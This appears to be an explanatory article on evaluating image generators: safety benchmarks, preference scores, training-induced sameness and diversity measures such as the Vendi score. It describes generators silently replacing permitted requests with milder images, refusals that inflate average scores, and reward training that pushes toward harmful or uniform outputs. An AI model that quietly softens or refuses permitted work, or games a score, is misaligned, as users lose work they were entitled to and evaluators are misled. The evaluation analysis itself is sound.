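Independent benchmarks apply the same standard to several companies' generators. On T2ISafety, a public benchmark of harmful requests, *A Safety Report* gives safe rates of 52% for Google's Nano Banana Pro and 40% for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. Both did particularly badly on violent and disturbing content.

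These results can't be compared directly with the rate of about 99% safe outputs that OpenAI's systems achieve on the company's own tests, because the prompts and standards differ. OpenAI's rules generally allow violence in artistic and fictional images, for example, and a benchmark may count some of those images as unsafe. A fair comparison would require running all the generators on the same prompts and grading each image by both the benchmark's standard and the provider's rules. Images that break the provider's rules show that the safeguards didn't work, while those that fail only the benchmark's standard suggest a disagreement about policy.

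*A Safety Report* also found that Nano Banana Pro often changes a harmful request and draws something milder, while Seedream tends either to block the request or to fulfill it. As a result, the images that get past Seedream's filters are often highly toxic. Two generators with the same safe rate could therefore differ in how bad their worst images are, so an evaluator should grade the severity of failures as well as count them.

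Changing the request has a cost that ordinary tests of over-refusal miss. If a medical illustrator asks for an open wound and receives a neat bandage, the generator hasn't refused anything, but the illustrator still doesn't have the picture. A test should therefore distinguish three results:

| Request | Image as requested | Milder image | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed by the rules | Correct | Hidden over-refusal | Over-refusal |
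| Forbidden by the rules | Harmful image | Safe | Safe |

To fill in this table, the evaluator can write pairs of similar requests, one allowed and one forbidden. For example, they might pair a first-aid poster showing a bleeding arm with a photorealistic image of a named person being injured. The evaluator checks each image against its prompt with yes-or-no questions like those used for prompt fidelity. If the generator handles both requests in a pair the same way, it is probably responding to their shared subject rather than to what makes one of them harmful.

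### What a preference score records

A refusal produces no image, so an average of preference scores leaves it out. Suppose generator A fulfills 1,000 allowed requests. Its images average 7.5 for 800 of the requests and 5.0 for the other 200, which are more difficult, so its overall average is 7.0. Given the same requests, generator B makes equally good images for the 800 but refuses the 200. Its average is 7.5, so it appears better than A even though none of its images are better.

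The evaluator should compare preference scores only on requests that both generators fulfilled, and report refusals separately. Counting each refusal as zero would be arbitrary, because preference scores have no natural zero.

A harmful image can get a high preference score if it is well made and matches its prompt, as an edit that undresses a woman can. PickScore may even score such images higher because it tends to favor nudity.

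Popularity measures have the same weakness. A company that judged Grok's image feature by its use would have counted every request to undress someone as a success. On 6 January, while Grok was posting these images, X's head of product announced that a surge of traffic had produced the highest engagement in the company's history. He didn't mention the images, and they may not explain the whole surge.

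Training on a preference score can make an image generator more likely to produce harmful images if the training prompts include forbidden requests. Reinforcement learning encourages the images that score best, and for a forbidden request these may be the ones that fulfill it most completely. A developer can remove such prompts from the training set, or cancel the reward for any image that a safety monitor flags, in the same way as the veto used for FLUX.2-dev. Canceling the reward works only for harm that the monitor can detect.

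## Checking whether the images are all alike

A generator can follow every prompt and safety rule and still give its users very similar images. An evaluator can't detect this from a single image and has to compare several. The kind of similarity they can detect depends on how they make the comparison.

| Comparison | What sameness means for users |
|---|---|
| One prompt, one generator, different seeds | Someone who wants alternatives gets near-copies |
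| Different prompts, one generator | Unrelated scenes share a look, such as golden light |
| One prompt, different generators | Switching to another service doesn't bring a new look |

A generator can do well when images from the same prompt are compared but badly when images from different prompts are compared. For example, it might draw a castle, a harbor and a kitchen from ten angles each, but always at sunset.

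### Two measures of variety

Both common measures start from a similarity score for each pair of images. A vision model compares the two images, much as CLIPScore compares an image with its prompt. The score is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for images with nothing in common. The simpler measure is the average score over all pairs in a set.

The other measure is the Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng proposed in *The Vendi Score* (2022). The evaluator puts the similarities of n images into a table K with n rows and n columns, divides every entry by n, and computes the eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_n of the result. These add up to 1, like shares, so they have an entropy:

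Vendi score = exp(−(λ₁ ln λ₁ + λ₂ ln λ₂ + … + λ_n ln λ_n))

If the images fall into groups of exact copies, and the groups have nothing in common, the nonzero eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the set. The score is an effective number of different images. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) explains that it runs from 1, when all the images are identical, to n, the number of images, when they are completely dissimilar.

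| Set of four images | Average similarity | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies of one image | 1.00 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| Two copies each of two unrelated images | 0.33 | 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0 | 2.00 |
| Four images, each pair with similarity 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.50, 0.17, 0.17, 0.17 | 3.46 |

The last two sets have the same average similarity, but only the Vendi score shows that one of them contains just two pictures.

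Random flaws can make images seem more varied on either measure. If four images share one composition and every pair has a similarity of 0.9, their Vendi score is 1.42. If a weaker generator draws the same composition but adds a melted hand to one image and a stray object to another, the similarities might fall to 0.6 and the Vendi score would rise to 2.56, although no user would count these flaws as new ideas. An evaluator should therefore discard flawed images and those that don't match the prompt before measuring variety. The sets being compared should then be the same size, because a set's Vendi score can't exceed the number of images in it.

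### What OneIG-Bench measures

*OneIG-Bench* (2025) scores diversity by measuring how similar images made from the same prompt are, using a model called DreamSim, and subtracting the average similarity from 1. None of the nine earlier benchmarks in its comparison, including GenEval and DPG-Bench, has a diversity score.

| Generator | Prompt fidelity | Match with a requested style | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
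| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.565 | 0.383 | 0.429 |
| SDXL | 0.688 | 0.332 | 0.296 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.809 | 0.353 | 0.225 |
| Kolors 2.0 | 0.820 | 0.360 | 0.300 |
| Seedream 3.0 | 0.818 | 0.413 | 0.277 |
| Show-o2-7B | 0.817 | 0.317 | 0.177 |
| GPT-4o | 0.851 | 0.462 | 0.151 |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 has the highest diversity largely because it often fails to draw what the prompt describes, so *OneIG-Bench* advises comparing diversity only between generators with similar fidelity. Kolors and Show-o2 are within 0.003 of each other on fidelity, but Kolors scores 0.300 on diversity and Show-o2 only 0.177. A generator can therefore follow prompts about as well as Show-o2 and still produce more varied images.

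Short prompts test diversity better because they leave more for the generator to decide. Imagen 4's diversity score was 0.276 on prompts of fewer than 30 words and 0.149 on prompts of more than 60. GPT-4o scored only 0.177 on the short prompts.

These generators date from 2025 or earlier, but some newer ones have the same weakness. *Nucleus-Image* (2026), which introduces an open generator with a diversity of 0.193, lists low diversity as a known limitation. It also reports an overall OneIG-Bench score, but this is the plain average of five measures, which hides the low diversity. OpenAI's generator gets 0.533 overall, and doubling its diversity would raise that only to 0.563. Generators differ far more on text rendering, from almost 0 to about 0.9, so text rendering affects the ranking much more than diversity does.

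The diversity score also compares only images made from the same prompt. A generator that gave every scene the same golden light could still score well if it varied the poses and camera angles.

### Why training on a score narrows the range

If a developer maximizes only the average score, the generator does best by making the single highest-scoring image every time, which researchers call mode collapse. Jena and colleagues proved this in 2024 and concluded that the objective itself causes the collapse, so correcting the score's errors wouldn't prevent it. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) reaches the same result for groups of similar images, where the generator ends up making images only from the group with the highest average reward.

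In practice, training doesn't make every image identical, but it makes them visibly more alike. Jena and colleagues generated images of an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn from the same six seeds before and after training SDXL on PickScore. The original images varied in pose and background, and training removed most of that variation.

The usual protection is the penalty for drifting from the original generator, with strength β. Under that penalty, the best possible generator makes image x with probability:

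q(x) = p(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here p(x) is the image's original probability, r(x) is its score, and Z is the constant that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Some papers multiply the score by β instead of dividing by it. For example, *Aligning Few-Step Generative Models by Amortizing Sample-based Variational Inference* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses exp(β × r(x)), so a large β in that formula means a weak penalty.

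Suppose a generator draws in three styles, which make up 50%, 30% and 20% of its images and score 0, 1 and 2.

| | Style A (score 0) | Style B (score 1) | Style C (score 2) | Effective number of styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.80 |
| After training, β = 1 | 17.9% | 29.2% | 52.9% | 2.73 |
| After training, β = 0.25 | 0.1% | 2.7% | 97.2% | 1.14 |

The last column gives the Vendi score for a large set of images, assuming that images in the same style are identical and images in different styles have nothing in common. With β at 1, the score hardly changes, although style C has replaced style A as the most common style. An evaluator who tracked only diversity would miss that shift, so they would also need to check each style's share of the images. With β at 0.25, the generator effectively has one style left.

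The penalty strength, β, is difficult to choose because the right value depends on the generator. When Jena and colleagues trained on PickScore, SDXL made good images at a β of 10, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that value and did best at 0.1. Each value they tried required a separate training run of 32 GPU-hours.

### Methods for keeping variety

Jena and colleagues also proposed a remedy that works after training. The early denoising steps settle the composition and the later ones add detail, so the method relies mostly on the original generator at first and gradually switches to the trained one. The user can choose how quickly to switch. People who compared the images found them more varied and better than those from the trained generator alone.

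Other methods change the reward. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey of one family of reinforcement-learning methods, describes a bonus for unusual images:

new reward = score + λ / number of images in the same cluster

Suppose λ is 1 and a prompt has ten images, eight that look alike and two that are unlike any other. Each of the eight gets a bonus of 0.125 and each of the two gets 1, so an unusual image can score 0.875 lower and still earn the same reward. But a badly malformed image is also unlike the others, so the bonus needs a separate penalty for flaws, or the generator may learn to produce flawed images. The survey mentions DivGenBench, a benchmark specifically for the loss of variety caused by preference training.

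Rewriting prompts can also make images more alike. *Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, Millon and colleagues) describes a language model that expands users' short prompts into detailed descriptions for the company Krea's image generator. When the team trained the language model to improve the quality of the resulting images, it tended to learn one safe, high-scoring house style. They added a reward for differences between the images made from each prompt. They tried phasing this reward out during training, but variety quickly collapsed once its weight became too small, so they kept it on throughout.

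A small add-on for Krea 2's fast version shows why a preference score is a poor check on such methods. According to its model card, *krea2 turbo sda*, the add-on raised the average CLIP distance between images by 85%, while the HPSv2.1 preference score barely changed, going from 0.2990 to 0.2987. But the 85% figure makes the improvement sound larger than it is, because the average similarity only fell from 0.970 to 0.945. The images also gained about 21% in fine texture, which may account for some of the added distance.

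### Looks that nobody requested

Training can also spread one look across unrelated prompts. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* measured this in a method that uses a judge model to correct a generator's mistakes. When an image fails, the judge rewrites the prompt more explicitly, and the generator learns to respond to the original prompt as it would to the rewritten one. When an image showed three monkeys instead of four, the judge's rewrite corrected the number but also added a mossy log and golden sunset light. The judge added an unrequested setting or lighting in 59–74% of its rewrites.

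To test whether the generator would adopt such a habit, the researchers told the judge to put a sunset in every rewrite. The share of sunset images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium rose from 2.2% to over 80%. The generator can also exaggerate a habit the judge has without being told. In one run without the instruction, the judge mentioned warm light in 4.5% of its rewrites, and the trained generator drew sunsets in 25.9% of its images.

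In the proposed solution, the judge writes one description with a gap in it. The program fills the gap once with what the user asked for ("four") and once with what the image showed ("three"), and trains on the difference between the generator's two responses. The log and the sunset are in both versions, so they cancel out. Even with the judge biased toward sunsets, only 2.4% of images had sunsets after training, and the score on GenEval 2 rose from 19.6 to 30.2. The method still shifted the generator's output somewhat. With the ordinary judge, the share of images with plain backgrounds rose from 62% to 76%.

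GenEval 2's scoring method doesn't penalize unrequested lighting, so a fidelity test can miss one style taking over a generator's images. An evaluator can check for this by listing traits such as sunset light, blurred backgrounds and centered subjects, and counting how often each appears in images for a few hundred prompts that mention none of them. Comparing these counts with counts from the generator before training shows which traits the training made more common.

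### Sameness across generators

Many people recognize an "AI look", which *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) describes as shiny and bright, with waxy skin and too much background blur. The essay reports it in images from Midjourney, Google and OpenAI. Lee, Millon and colleagues also say that many systems have converged on a few default looks. In a 2026 conference talk summarized by AI Engineer, Krea's Lee showed four varied images of a burning skull from Krea 2 above four similar orange skulls labeled "ChatGPT 2". These are observations rather than measurements, and Krea has a commercial interest in the comparison.

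To measure convergence, the evaluator gives two generators the same prompts and compares the average similarity between their images with the average similarity among each generator's own images. If images from the same generator have a similarity of 0.80 and images from different generators 0.78, switching generators adds almost no variety. If the similarity between generators is 0.50 instead, each generator has its own look.

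A likely cause of the similarity is that many developers filter and train with the same few scores. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025) summarizes Krea's 2025 argument that taste varies in too many ways for a single score to represent it. The popular scores also share biases, such as those toward portraits of women, soft focus and bright images.

A score fitted to everyone's choices can even favor a look that is nobody's first choice. Suppose a third of users love stark images, a third love ornate ones and a third love dark ones. Each group rates its favorite style 10, the other two styles 2, and a bland compromise 7. Two thirds of users then choose the compromise over any one of the three styles, so the Bradley–Terry formula scores it ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than each. If all four looks start with equal shares and β is 0.25, training raises the compromise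 from 25% of images to 84%.

Krea responded by building a generator around a deliberate taste. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* describes the result as an "opinionated" model that avoids the oversaturated AI look. Several such models would make services differ more from one another, but each service could still give its own users a single look.

Generators may also reproduce traits of other generators whose images are in their training data. Lee, Millon and colleagues removed AI-generated images from the first stage of Krea 2's training because they found that even a small proportion biased the output.

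Another experiment suggests that images can converge without new training. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) had SDXL draw a picture from a prompt, had a second model describe it, and used the description as the next prompt. They repeated this 100 times for each of 100 varied starting prompts, at each of seven settings for how random the descriptions were. The 700 final descriptions fell into 12 clusters, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors.

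The number 12 warrants some caution because a clustering program will divide any collection into groups, and some of these 12 are broad, such as landscapes and animals with dramatic lighting. Clustering the starting prompts in the same way would show how much variety the loop removed. The researchers also asked for descriptions in "vivid, artistic terms" of at most 50 words, which may have encouraged dramatic scenes and discarded unusual details.

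The image generator may not be the main cause of the sameness either. When Hintze and colleagues combined four generators with four describing models, the choice of describing model explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the text changed at each step, while the choice of generator explained only 0.2%. A company that lets models describe, judge and redraw images without human involvement should therefore test the whole loop for sameness.

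Doshi and Hauser, whom Hintze and colleagues cite, found in 2024 that people's use of generative AI made their individual work more creative but new work as a whole less diverse. They studied short stories, so the size of the effect may differ for images, but their finding shows how every user can be satisfied while the public gets less variety.

### When a narrow default is acceptable

A consistent default look is often useful. Someone illustrating a manual wants 20 pictures that look alike, and Lee, Millon and colleagues themselves call the systems with narrow defaults effective production tools. For such users, low diversity is a fault only if they can't get a different look when they want one.

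GPT-4o's results support the reply that users who want variety can simply ask for it. It had the lowest diversity of all the generators in *OneIG-Bench* but matched requested styles best, so it could produce more styles than it did by default. But some generators override requests for unusual looks. Asking also requires users to know what they want, and Lee, Millon and colleagues report that real prompts are often short and leave much unspecified. If nine in ten prompts don't mention a style, nine in ten images will have the default look, however many styles the generator can produce. An evaluator should therefore measure variety both with plain prompts and with prompts that ask for different looks.

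Users' prompts also cause some of the sameness. If thousands of users ask for a neon city at night, their images will look alike whichever generator they use. To separate the two causes, an evaluator has to give every generator the same prompts. *OneIG-Bench* does this, so the gap between Kolors and Show-o2 can't come from their users' habits.

Some of the sameness that seems to come from prompts may instead come from text that the service adds without showing the user. BAGEL, an open generator, can reason in writing before it generates an image. On short prompts, turning this on raised its fidelity from 0.782 to 0.824 but lowered its diversity from 0.344 to 0.244. Part of the drop in diversity may be due to fewer mistakes, but the written reasoning may also fill in details missing from the prompt the same way each time. Where a service allows it, the evaluator should run the test with prompt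 rewriting on and off.
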